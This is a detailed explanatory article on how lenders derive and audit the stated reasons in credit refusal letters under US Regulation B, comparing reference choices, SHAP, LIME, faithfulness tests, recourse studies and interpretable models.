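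Agus Sudjianto, one of the six Wells Fargo authors, has since worked with Burakov to measure how much the choice of reference matters when all the candidates are close to the line. They invented a population of borrowers so that they would know each one's true risk of default. They sorted the credit data into six groups: revolving credit (mainly cards), missed payments, age of the credit file, recent applications for credit, instalment debt and public records such as bankruptcy. They also built interactions into the true risk formula, so that heavy card use, for instance, raised the risk more for people who had been seriously late with payments.

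They ran the simulation five times, with 300,000 new records each time. In each run, they trained a gradient-boosted model on 100,000 of them, set the cut-off to refuse the riskiest 20 percent, and explained 400 refusals. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people from a narrow band who had only just passed. In one version, they picked the 50 at random from the band. In the other, they picked the 50 most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the model's trees sorted the two records into the same final branch.

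Switching between these versions changed the leading factor for 32 percent of refused applicants. The most common change, affecting 11 percent, was from missed payments to revolving credit. Keeping the references fixed and replacing the trained model with the true risk formula left the leading factor the same for 93.2 percent. Models built with two other boosting packages gave the same leading factor as the original for at least 94 percent. In this simulation, the choice of comparison affected the leading factor far more than the model's errors did.

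The 32 percent comes from one invented population and one pair of reference policies, and the trained models were unusually close to the truth. It also overstates the effect on a letter that gives four reasons, since any two lists of four drawn from six groups have at least two in common. A letter that gives only one or two reasons would change more. Every reference in both versions had barely passed, so choosing references that barely pass is not enough to determine which reasons a letter gives.

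The single-applicant case, the borrower with a recent serious delinquency, shows how the change happens. The figures are shares of the gap in log-odds, and a positive figure counts against the applicant.

| Factor | Random barely approved applicants | Most similar barely approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
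| Recent applications | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Only 54 percent of the random group had an account at least 30 days past due, and their average card use was 53 percent, the same as the applicant's, so only the applicant's missed payments stood out. Everyone in the similar group had an account past due, but they used only 27 percent of their credit on average, so the applicant's card use stood out instead. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the shift between the two factors was the largest of its kind, so the case is extreme.

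When a lender compares an applicant with similar references, the explanation leaves out whatever she shares with them. This can helpfully show her what people with a record like hers did differently, but it can also hide the main factor against her. This applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue. If the lender compared her only with other late payers, it could send a letter that gave one reason and left out the overdue account.

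### Inputs that move together

The same file shows why a lender should group related inputs before calculating the reasons for a refusal. The applicant owed $16,229 on limits of $30,809, or 53 percent. If the lender treated card use as a separate input and replaced it with the reference value of 27 percent, the balance and limit would still imply 53 percent. The model would still produce a score, but no such borrower can exist, so the training data can't show whether the score is sensible.

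Baseline Shapley and marginal SHAP both depend on hybrid records of this kind. Lee and colleagues give the example of a refused loan applicant aged 35, whose file also lists a "life stage" of "middle". Age fully determines life stage in their data. Kernel SHAP still scores hybrids such as a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older", and it ranks life stage as the leading reason. The researchers' method, RelShap, uses only combinations that the database permits. It attributes none of the refusal to life stage and ranks age first. The researchers calculated both results exactly, so the difference is not due to random sampling.

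In tests where Lee and colleagues knew which input was dominant, RelShap identified it and Kernel SHAP did not. But RelShap can conflict with the US duty. Suppose the model's trees split on life stage and never on age. The lender then scored life stage, so a letter that named only age would be inaccurate, even though age would have provided the same information.

A lender can avoid this dispute by treating linked inputs as one factor and replacing them together. Sudjianto and Burakov do this with balance, limit and card use. Nair and colleagues recommend it for any strongly correlated inputs, because even a possible hybrid can lie outside the range of the data.

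In the Wells Fargo illustration, which used simulated records of 50,000 customers, the researchers grouped ten inputs into five factors. One refused applicant had a predicted default risk of 86 percent. Before grouping, the four largest contributions were the number of accounts 30 days past due (31 percent of the gap), the amount past due (29 percent), the age of the applicant's credit (27 percent) and the number of accounts 60 days past due (17 percent). Three of the four reasons in the letter would have described the same problem. After grouping, past-due accounts made up 76 percent of the gap and credit age 30 percent. Factors in the applicant's favour offset the excess over 100 percent.

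Grouping inputs can also change which reason comes first. Suppose a model has three inputs for missed payments that each add 8 points of risk, while card use adds 10. Card use comes first when the lender lists each input separately. If the lender combines the three missed-payment inputs, they add 24 points and move ahead of card use.

The lender has to group the inputs before it calculates their shares. Adding up the shares of separate inputs afterwards generally gives a different answer, because replacing inputs together produces different hybrids from replacing them one at a time. In the Wells Fargo case, the shares of the three past-due inputs added up to 4.55 when calculated separately, but their share as a group was 4.48. That difference is harmless, but grouping also raised the share for credit age from 1.57 to 1.79, even though credit age was in a group of its own. Sudjianto and Burakov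 warn that lenders therefore cannot, in general, get group results by adding up the output of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models.

Grouping does not remove every odd hybrid, because the calculation still combines one person's missed payments with another's card use. Sudjianto and Burakov did not check whether those combinations were plausible. Their model's typical error on the hybrids was 0.24 to 0.27 log-odds units, about the same as on refused applicants' real records. That is reassuring for their simulation, which contained no hard rules linking one group to another. Real credit files may contain such rules. For example, a file opened six months ago cannot show a missed payment from a year ago.

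The way a lender encodes an input also affects the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that sorting age into bands can change how important it appears in the explanation of one person's result. The paper notes that a vendor worried about being challenged for using age could look for an encoding that makes age seem less important while the explanation still agrees with the prediction. Grouping can similarly let a lender play down an awkward factor.

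### Ranking the factors and knowing their direction

The lender then lists the factors that raised the risk score most. Factors with negative shares counted in the applicant's favour, so they do not belong in the letter. One factor's share can exceed the whole gap, as missed payments did in the extreme case, because favourable factors offset part of that share.

The lender still has to choose a scale on which to divide the gap. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds, the scale on which developers usually fit these models, but say their method also works with probabilities. When three or more factors interact, the two scales can produce different rankings. Near-ties are another difficulty. In the ten-person example, marginal SHAP separated card use from credit history by only 0.1, and a slightly different population could have reversed their order.

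A more serious problem is that a factor can count against someone for a reason she would never guess. The applicant in the extreme case had a credit file more than 24 years old. When she was compared with the random references, the age of her file still counted against her by 0.40, making it the second reason on the list. Sudjianto and Burakov built their risk formula so that a young file lowered the risk for people with heavy card use, and they do not suggest that real lending works this way. But a learned model can pick up such a reversal from its training data. The lender could then write "length of credit history", which the regulation allows, and almost anyone would conclude that her history was too short.

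Lenders can rule out such reversals with monotonicity constraints, which allow the score to move in only one direction as an input gets worse. If the risk score can never fall as missed payments increase, replacing the reference's missed payments with a higher number can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. This is true whatever order the inputs are replaced in, so the averaged share cannot have the wrong sign.

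Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should satisfy such constraints where lenders know whether an input should raise or lower the risk. They constrained six of their ten inputs. On new data, the constrained neural network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for an unconstrained one. This result comes from one simulated dataset, so it doesn't show that constraints never reduce accuracy, and they would reduce it wherever a reversal is real. Total debt was among the inputs left unconstrained. The applicant with the 86 percent default risk owed far more than the reference applicant, but the extra debt lowered the risk score.

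They also object to models whose scores jump, because two nearly identical applicants can then get very different scores. Boosted trees have this defect, although combining many trees makes the jumps small. The researchers acknowledge that the objection applies at least as strongly to scorecards that sort people into bands, so it gives little reason to think learned models are worse in this respect.

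### Turning factors into wording

The last step replaces numbers with a phrase, usually one the lender prepared in advance. The groups in this table come from the Wells Fargo illustration, and the phrases are examples of what a lender might write.

| Inputs in the group | Possible phrase | What the applicant cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Average card balance; total debt | Amount owed | Whether the problem is her cards or all her loans |
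| Time since first credit account | Length of credit history | Whether it is too short or too long |
| Share of all accounts, and of cards, more than half used | Use of available credit | Which accounts counted |
| Accounts 30 and 60 days past due; amount past due | Delinquent accounts | How many, how recent or how large |
| Credit inquiries in 12 months; card inquiries in 24 months | Recent credit inquiries | Which inquiries counted and over what period |

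Grouping inputs makes the calculation more reliable but the wording less informative. In the extreme case, the calculation with similar references attributed 1.14 of the gap to revolving credit. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, that figure alone doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them. The applicant's balance was about twice the references' average, while her limit was similar, so high card use is a reasonable interpretation. But the lender has to infer this from the records, because the calculation treated all three inputs as one.

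The distinction matters because an applicant with a high balance could pay it down, while one with a low limit might ask for an increase. If the lender's only phrase for the group is "balances too high", some applicants whose real problem is a low limit will get a false reason. The lender could calculate shares within the group, but then it must again avoid hybrids in which the balance, limit and ratio don't match. It would be easier to choose the phrase by comparing the applicant's entries with the references' entries, group by group, but this shows only how the records differ, not which differences moved the score.

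### What Regulation B settles and what it leaves to the lender

The regulation rules out some choices, such as a method that attributes a refusal to inputs the model ignores. A lender that compares refused applicants with barely approved applicants, or with all applicants, can cite the CFPB's comments as some support for that choice.

The common practice of comparing everyone with a nearly perfect record has less support, because such a record belongs to neither group. Even on a scorecard, it favours giving factors with a wide range of points as reasons, including those on which most approved applicants also score well below the top. A lender that uses it would have to show that its results are "substantially similar" to those of an approved method.

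The requirement that results be similar makes the rules hard to apply. Comment 5's first example takes an average over applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, which fits a random sample from that band better than a selection of the people most like the applicant. If selecting those people gives a different leading reason a third of the time, the results may not count as similar. But the comment doesn't say how to measure similarity, or whether similar results means the same set of reasons or the same order. Its two approved methods can also disagree with each other on an ordinary scorecard.

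How to divide joint effects between factors is also unsettled. Shanklin and colleagues accept that Shapley attribution has a sound rationale, since it avoids counting one joint penalty in full against two factors. But they find nothing in the regulation that requires principal reasons to be chosen by each factor's share of the gap, and the letter does not include those shares. A lender could instead rank factors by how much fixing each one alone would improve the score.

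The lender also decides how to group its inputs and how to word the result, as long as the wording is accurate and specific. Neither the regulation nor its comments require the lender to tell the applicant whom it compared her with. Two lenders could buy the same model, refuse the same woman and send her different reasons, and both might comply. Anyone checking one of those letters will need the model, the lender's groupings and its rule for choosing whom to compare the applicant with.

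## Checking whether the stated reasons are accurate and useful

Suppose an auditor has all of these, along with the applicant's file and the letter the lender sent her. The auditor can run the model on any record, real or invented, and compare the letter with what the model does. The auditor checks accuracy first, because wrong reasons can mislead the applicant about everything else. But accurate reasons can also be useless to her, so the auditor has to check their usefulness too.

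### Three tests that can disagree

Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues examine eight, and prove that three well-known ones can rank the same explanations in different orders. In all three, the tester changes part of the applicant's record and runs the model again. Two come from research on models that process text, where the tester deletes words. In a credit file, the tester can instead replace an entry with the reference applicant's, which in effect repairs the entry. The scores below are risk scores, so a high score favours refusal.

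Infidelity measures how well the lender's calculated shares predict changes in the score. The auditor repairs some entries, adds up the shares that the lender's method gave them, and compares the total with the actual fall:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall in score − actual fall in score)²

A perfect set of shares scores zero. US letters do not contain shares, so the auditor has to get them from the lender's records. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the auditor needs only the list of reasons.

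To measure sufficiency, the auditor leaves the named factors alone and repairs everything else:

sufficiency = her score − her score with everything except the named factors repaired

Despite the name, a low figure is good. It means that the named factors produce nearly the whole score by themselves. To measure comprehensiveness, the auditor does the reverse:

comprehensiveness = her score − her score with only the named factors repaired

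Here a high figure is good, because it means that much of the score depended on the named factors.

Shanklin and colleagues' proof uses a model with four yes-or-no inputs, which can stand for four shortcomings (A, B, C and D) in a credit file. An applicant with all four scores 20, and one with none scores 0. Starting from 20, fixing A alone would lower the score by 12, B alone by 3, C alone by 2 and D alone by 1. The table compares three explanations of the score of 20, each of which leads to a letter with two reasons.

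| Reasons in the letter | Shares given to A, B, C and D | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test favours a different letter because A raises the score mostly in combination with other shortcomings. Repairing A lowers the score by 12 when the other three shortcomings are present, but an applicant with only A and B would score 1. The letter that names A and B therefore does badly on sufficiency, even though the shares behind it exactly predict the effect of repairing any one shortcoming. Adding a shortcoming never lowers the score, so the model is not bizarre.

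More careful measurement would not settle this, because each test correctly assesses a different claim. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and two colleagues that found some such measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", but their own conclusion is milder. An auditor has to choose the test that fits how people use the explanation and be ready to defend that choice.

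Regulation B helps somewhat with that choice. A lender may not leave out a principal reason, and two of the tests can reveal an omission. If the model would have approved someone with only the named shortcomings, the refusal also depended on something else. If the model would still refuse the applicant after she had fixed all of them, the rest of her file was enough for a refusal. Neither result proves that the letter is unlawful, because when an applicant's shortfall is spread over twenty factors, any list of four can fail both tests, and the official comments discourage longer lists.

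### A letter with room for two reasons

The choice of test also matters in the earlier credit example from Shanklin and colleagues. The applicant's risk score of 9.5 is the sum of 3 points for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries and 4 for combining heavy card use with a short credit history. The letter based on Shapley values lists delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either her card use or her short history would lower her score more than correcting either listed reason.

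It is tempting to conclude that the letter is simply wrong. Applying the tests to every possible pair of reasons gives a less tidy picture:

| Two reasons in the letter | Fall in score if she repairs both (comprehensiveness) | Part of the score the two do not produce (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Delinquency and card use (or history) | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries and card use (or history) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
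| Card use and history | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The Shapley letter scores highest of the four on sufficiency, but a letter that pairs delinquency with either half of the joint penalty scores higher on comprehensiveness.

A lender might try to fix this by ranking the factors by how much repairing each one alone would achieve. The figures would then be 4 for card use, 4 for history, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so the letter would name card use and history. That pair scores worst in the table on comprehensiveness, because repairing either factor removes the penalty and repairing the other then gains the applicant nothing.

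This ranking also fails for the penalty mentioned earlier, which applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, the letter would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a rule to replace Shapley attribution. They argue only that a lender using it should explain why dividing joint effects fairly matters more than telling people about the most consequential problem in their file.

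An auditor can examine combinations that don't fit in a letter, and so does not need a perfect rule. This can take little extra computation, because calculating exact Shapley shares already requires the lender to run the model on every mixture of the two records. Each figure in the table above comes from one of those mixtures, and ten factors make only 45 pairs. If repairing some unnamed factor or pair would have done far more than repairing the named ones, the auditor should check the entries for that factor or pair for errors first.

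### Commercial tools on real credit files

Invented cases prove that the tests can disagree, but they don't show how well existing tools perform. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools that lenders can buy. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, ran the study with Stanford researchers, and they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools in the context of lending rules. Seven companies took part, six of them in the work on adverse action notices, and the researchers also tested their own versions of open-source tools.

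The data came from one of the three main US credit bureaus and covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers trained four models to predict serious repayment problems within two years. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does, and a small neural network used 44 inputs each. A boosted-tree model and a larger neural network used 652. The researchers then sampled 3,000 applicants whom the boosted-tree model would refuse and recorded the four inputs that each tool identified as driving each refusal.

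Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. First, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the matching applicants too. Second, they improved the four inputs, within the range found in the data, and counted how many of the 3,000 the model would then approve. For comparison, they did the same with four inputs picked at random.

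Most of the tools used either SHAP or LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's scores for records similar to the applicant's, then takes the reasons from the linear model.

| Source of the four reasons | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Refusals reversed, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, complex models |
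|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful inputs | 9% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| Random inputs | 27% | 33% | 2% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did far better than LIME on both tests. LIME did hardly better than chance, and improving the inputs it identified slightly raised the predicted risk on average. This is good evidence that a lender with a suitable tool can find reasons related to the refusal, even in a model with hundreds of inputs.

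On the logistic regression, SHAP does better on average in the lookalike test, and LIME does better in the reversal test. These averages cover only four SHAP tools and three LIME tools, whose individual results overlap, so the disagreement between the tests may mean little. Still, it is the kind of disagreement that Shanklin and colleagues' proof predicts, and it appears here with real credit files and a simple model.

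A small difference in how the tools ranked inputs also mattered. Some used SHAP but ranked inputs by the absolute size of their shares, so an input that strongly helped the applicant can appear among the reasons for refusing her. On complex models, the worst of these tools named inputs whose lookalikes the model approved 24 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the worst tool that ranked inputs only by how much they hurt the applicant. An auditor can catch this mistake by checking the signs of the shares.

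The model refused 96 percent of the lookalikes found with the better SHAP tools, yet improving the named inputs reversed only 13 percent of refusals. One reason for the gap is that many of the 3,000 applicants were far from approval, and changing four of 652 inputs has a limited effect. Another is correlation. People who match on one measure of late payment usually match on several others, so a named input's result in the lookalike test partly reflects the inputs correlated with it. In principle, an input that the model ignored could pass this test if it was correlated with one that the model used, so an auditor should not rely on lookalikes alone. Blattner and colleagues also tried improving the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones instead, and the inputs named by the better SHAP tools did better every time.

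The study also couldn't cover how lenders turn inputs into the phrases in a letter, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs. The researchers hadn't refined their models as a lender would. Because the true reasons weren't known, the results show that some tools did better than others and better than chance, but they don't show that the reasons were right.

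### Different methods and different models

Even the better tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal. Two tools that ranked inputs by harmful SHAP shares had, on average, 1.8 of their four inputs in common on the complex models and 2.4 on the logistic regression. For pairs of LIME tools, the averages were 0.3 on the complex models and 1.1 on the logistic regression.

Some of this disagreement is trivial. One tool may pick 60-day delinquencies and another 90-day ones, and a letter would describe both in the same words. Blattner and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement disappears once they allow for related inputs, but their figures only partly support this. Sorting the inputs into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised agreement between the better tools on complex models only to about 2.3 out of four. Sorting them by loan type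 raised it to 3.1, but with just four categories, lists could easily match by chance, and even the LIME tools reached 2.4.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy overview of the same research, still recommends grouping related inputs, because a handful of individual inputs explains so little of a complex model. That seems right for the applicant, who doesn't need to distinguish between two measures of late payment. Even with grouping, though, two reputable tools could produce letters that differ in one or two of their four reasons.

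An auditor can use a second explanation method to find which reasons in a letter depend on the lender's choice of method. Those reasons are worth testing directly on the model. Disagreement between the methods does not prove the letter wrong, since the two may measure different things.

Changing the model can alter the reasons even more than changing the tool. The boosted-tree model and the larger neural network were almost equally accurate, ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 87.1 and 86.0 percent of the time, respectively. But when the researchers used the better SHAP tools to explain both models' scores for the same person, only 30 percent of the inputs matched. This somewhat exaggerates the difference a customer would see, because they counted only exact matches. They also chose people whom the boosted-tree model refused, and the neural network may have approved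 some of them.

This result is compatible with Regulation B. A letter must describe the factors that this lender's model scored, and a different model may have scored them differently. An auditor therefore cannot refute a letter by building an equally accurate model and finding other reasons in it. But the result weakens the hope that applicants would learn where their credit falls short, because what they learn from one lender's letter may not apply to the next lender, or to the same lender after it retrains its model.

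When several explanations are defensible, the lender can choose which one to give. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argued in a 2022 paper that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings, where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Shanklin and colleagues cite that paper for the point that ambiguity lets a provider select explanations that are hard to contest. Lenders and refused applicants are often in this position, because the applicant may want grounds to challenge the decision and the lender would rather not supply any. A lender could choose methods, references and groupings that keep an awkward factor out of a letter without writing anything false.

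The FinRegLab results don't resolve this objection, because the companies in that study were trying to find the inputs that mattered most, and a lender might have other aims. The objection is strongest when people can see only the letter, and much weaker when an auditor can run the model and choose the comparisons instead of accepting the lender's. The auditor can also ask when the lender chose its method, since a lender that fixed its reference and groupings before refusing anyone had less opportunity to choose them for their results.

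### Whether the reasons help the applicant

A list of accurate reasons can fail as advice. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the belief that such lists are useful.

Applicants can use a stated reason only if they can turn the change it implies into an action. Someone whose refusal letter says her income is too low might move to a better-paid job. That would shorten her length of employment, which the model may also score, and she could be refused again. Waiting for a raise would have improved both. If the letter leaves out length of employment, it doesn't warn her that changing jobs could count against her.

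To say which change would be smallest, a lender also has to assume that different factors can be compared on one scale, and decide how much income is equivalent to a year in a job. Statistical methods usually base this rate on the spread of the training data. One lender's data might make the year equivalent to $5,000 and another's to $10,000, and neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for the applicant. That difficulty varies from person to person, and the lender could learn it only by collecting far more information about people's lives.

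The third assumption is that credit can be separated from the rest of a person's life. An applicant may want a new job for its health insurance, even if having been employed there only a short time lowers her credit score.

Finally, the model has to stay the same, respond consistently as a factor improves, and have only two outcomes. But lenders retrain their models regularly. They also set interest rates, so learning how to qualify for an expensive loan may not show an applicant how to get a cheaper one. A lender that gives advice has to choose which rate to aim for, and it could choose the one that earns it the most.

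These problems are most serious for counterfactual explanations, which recommend changes. A US lender can avoid giving bad advice by listing factors without saying what to do about them, but then the applicant has to guess what to change.

Cheon and colleagues devised a way to test whether acting on a listed factor would work. They take one factor at a time and consider every change to it that is possible in principle:

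responsiveness = number of possible changes that win approval ÷ number of possible changes

In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. She could reduce her loans to two, one or none. The model would approve her with two or none but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness score of two-thirds. Finding a guarantor would always work, so that scores 1. She can't change her age, so that scores 0.

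The researchers applied the test to three public datasets. They trained several models on each and listed the four factors that SHAP ranked highest for every refused person. The last column below shows how many lists contained no factor that could reverse the refusal on its own.

| Dataset and model | No change would work | Changing one factor is enough | Only changing several works | SHAP lists with no factor that works alone |
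|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 77.3% |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 82.3% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 100.0% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% | 99.1% |
| Give Me Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% | 46.8% |
| Give Me Credit, boosted trees | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% | 43.3% |

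The last column combines refused people who could not have won approval by changing any single factor with those who could have, but whose listed reasons did not include such a factor. With boosted trees on the home equity data, only 25.3 percent could have won approval by changing a single factor. Even a perfect list would have failed the other 74.7 percent, so the model accounts for most of SHAP's 82.3 percent failure rate. On the German data, a perfect list would have failed about 32 percent and SHAP failed 99 percent, so most of the failure came from the choice of reasons. Leaving out factors that nobody can change lowered SHAP's rate to 67 percent, still about twice the lowest possible rate.

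These estimates of recourse are optimistic because the researchers excluded only impossible changes, such as getting younger. They did not consider whether an applicant could afford a change or make it in time.

The logistic regressions did about as badly as the boosted trees, so SHAP lists often fail as advice even when the model simply adds up weighted inputs. Interactions between inputs therefore can't fully explain the failures. But the FinRegLab study suggests that complexity makes good advice harder to give. In the study, the companies looked for changes that would get each of the 3,000 applicants approved within a year. On average, their proposals succeeded for 80 percent of applicants with the logistic regression, using eight changes per applicant. They succeeded for 36 percent with the boosted trees, using 62 changes, and for 27 percent with the larger neural network, using 137.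 Many of the proposed changes were also larger than any the researchers had seen people make in a year.

Blattner and colleagues then compared these proposals with the reasons the same companies had given for the refusals. With the complex models, the two lists had no input in common for more than a third of applicants. The factors that best explain a refusal are often different from those worth changing, so the same four reasons may not serve both purposes.

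Changing a factor in the direction people would expect can also fail to win approval. Cheon and colleagues trained another boosted-tree model on the Give Me Credit data and found an applicant using 99 percent of her available credit. The model would approve her if she got down to 66 percent, refuse her at 55 percent, and approve her again at 50. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would win her approval was a drop of at least $581. Fewer than 7 percent of the SHAP and LIME lists contained even one factor that an applicant could change alone, in the expected direction, and be approved at any value past some threshold.

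Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a lender would use a model that rewarded a lower income. They may be right about lenders, because Cheon and colleagues built this model without monotonicity constraints, which would have prevented both cases. An auditor should check whether the lender used such constraints.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing only the factors an applicant could change to win approval, and giving no explanation to applicants who have no such factors. The lender would notify its developers or a regulator about those cases. This would make the lists better advice, but a US lender could not use them in place of the notice, because refused applicants are entitled to the principal reasons whether or not they can act on them. Someone with no way to win approval may have the most need to know that an error or her age was responsible. A responsiveness test is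 better as an addition to the notice.

More detail can mislead people too. FinRegLab gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments are a much worse sign when the mortgage is large. A letter that disclosed both factors together would be more accurate, but the borrower might respond by paying down her mortgage and falling behind on her other loans.

None of these studies shows what people understand when they read an explanation, but *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports an online experiment on that question by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer credit in the UK. Participants saw credit decisions with different kinds of explanation and had to spot any error in the applicant's data or the algorithm's logic. The kind of explanation significantly affected how well they judged the decisions, but the effect depended on the kind of error. Listing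 the data the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot and flawed logic easier to challenge, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary from an Australian finance industry body.

That result counts against the idea that longer letters help people correct their files. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that participants also welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. Applicants' satisfaction with a letter is therefore poor evidence that it works. The experiment tested whether people could spot mistakes, but a real applicant would also have to dispute the error and get the lender to reconsider.

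### An order for the audit

An auditor can run these tests in the following order. Failing any of the first five casts doubt on the letter's accuracy, which Regulation B requires. A letter that fails only the sixth may be lawful but of little use.

1. Rerun the decision with the model version and data from the day of the refusal, and confirm the score and the cut-off. If an officer made the final decision, find out what the officer reviewed.
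2. Compare the applicant's data with her application and credit report. Start with the entries whose correction would lower her risk score most, alone or in pairs, whether or not the letter names them.
3. Recalculate the reasons using the lender's recorded method, reference and groupings. Each reason in the letter should be a factor that the model scored and that counted against her.
4. Repair the named factors together and see whether the model approves her. Then restore them, repair everything else, and see whether it still refuses her. Compare the results with those for random factors and for factors closely correlated with the named ones.
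5. Repeat the calculation with other barely approved applicants as references and with a second method. If the leading reason changes, ask the lender to justify its choice and to show when it made it.
6. For each named factor, try the changes that the applicant could realistically make. Record which ones would win approval, in which direction and by how much, and check whether she could have worked that out from the wording.
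7. Do the same for a random sample of refusals, because a faulty method will sometimes produce a correct letter.

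## Choosing a model whose decisions can be explained

A lender can prevent many bad reasons when it chooses its model, whereas an audit catches them after the lender has sent them. The duty to give accurate reasons limits which models the lender can choose, even with the CFPB's circulars withdrawn. That limit is stricter for some kinds of model than for others.

### Models whose reasons can be read

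A scorecard is the easiest model to explain, but it cannot represent a combination such as heavy card use on a short history. An additive model with pair terms can. It has one curve for each characteristic and a small table for each of a few chosen pairs, and it adds up the values it reads from them:

f(x) = constant + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research. It consists of boosted trees, each of which may split on only one characteristic or one pair, so all the trees for any given characteristic combine into a single curve that can be plotted. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the model's explanation of a single prediction exact, because the contributions it lists are the ones the model added up to make that prediction. The city of Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine for its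 welfare model.

Suppose a model of this kind scores the woman with heavy card use and a short history. The figures below are log-odds of default, so a higher number counts against her.

| Term | Her value | Reference value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Length of history | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Card use and history together | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
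| Total | 1.4 | −1.0 | 2.4 |

The lender can take the first three rows directly from the model. The 0.7 in the fourth row belongs to two characteristics together, so the lender must either name the pair in the letter or divide the amount between them. To divide it by the Shapley rule, the lender needs two more values from the pair table. If the value is 0.1 for heavy use with a long history and −0.1 for light use with a short history, the rule assigns 0.45 of the 0.7 to card use and 0.25 to history. That brings the total for card use to 1.65 and the total for history to 0.75.

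The calculation is short because no term in the model involves more than two characteristics. The pairwise formula in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* needs four evaluations per pair, or at most 760 for twenty characteristics, compared with about a million runs for an unrestricted model. Having only single and pair terms also lets the lender add up the shares of three late-payment measures after the calculation and get exactly the group's share, which is not generally true of boosted trees.

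If the lender names the pair as a reason, the leading reason can depend on how the developer splits the effect between the curves and the pair table, even though naming the pair looks more honest than dividing it. The developer could take 0.3 off the card-use curve for everyone with heavy use and add 0.3 to the pair table for the same people. Nobody's score would change, but the differences would now be 0.9 for card use and 1.0 for the pair, so the combination would become the leading reason. The Shapley shares would still be 1.65 and 0.75, because they depend only on the scores. Developers usually prevent this with a rule that leaves in the pair table only what the separate curves cannot account for. That rule is a convention, and the lender should record it along with its other choices.

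A readable model shows exactly what makes up an applicant's score, but the lender still has to choose a reference applicant whose score to compare it with, and that choice matters as much as before.

Monotone models can still be hard to understand. Their constraints prevent a factor from affecting the decision in the wrong direction, but a monotone boosted model may contain hundreds of trees. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, counts such models as interpretable but says that only advanced technical practitioners can understand their results. It places explainable boosting machines in the middle of the range of interpretability. Short decision trees and rule lists are the easiest to understand, and a lender's lawyers and managers could probably use them directly.

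### Rudin's argument and the price in accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 paper she argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. She also expected a carefully built interpretable model to predict about as well as a black box on structured data with meaningful columns, such as credit files. She proposed that institutions should not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

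The argument about faithfulness applies fully to LIME, which explains a simpler stand-in for the model. It applies less to baseline Shapley attribution, which runs the lender's actual model and gives exact figures for the question asked. Four phrases in a letter also leave out most of an explainable boosting machine, but that model is interpretable, so anyone with its curves and tables can check the letter without trusting a second method. This matters if the lender has something to hide. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) cites research in which an adversary fooled both SHAP and LIME by exploiting the artificial records that these methods feed to the model.

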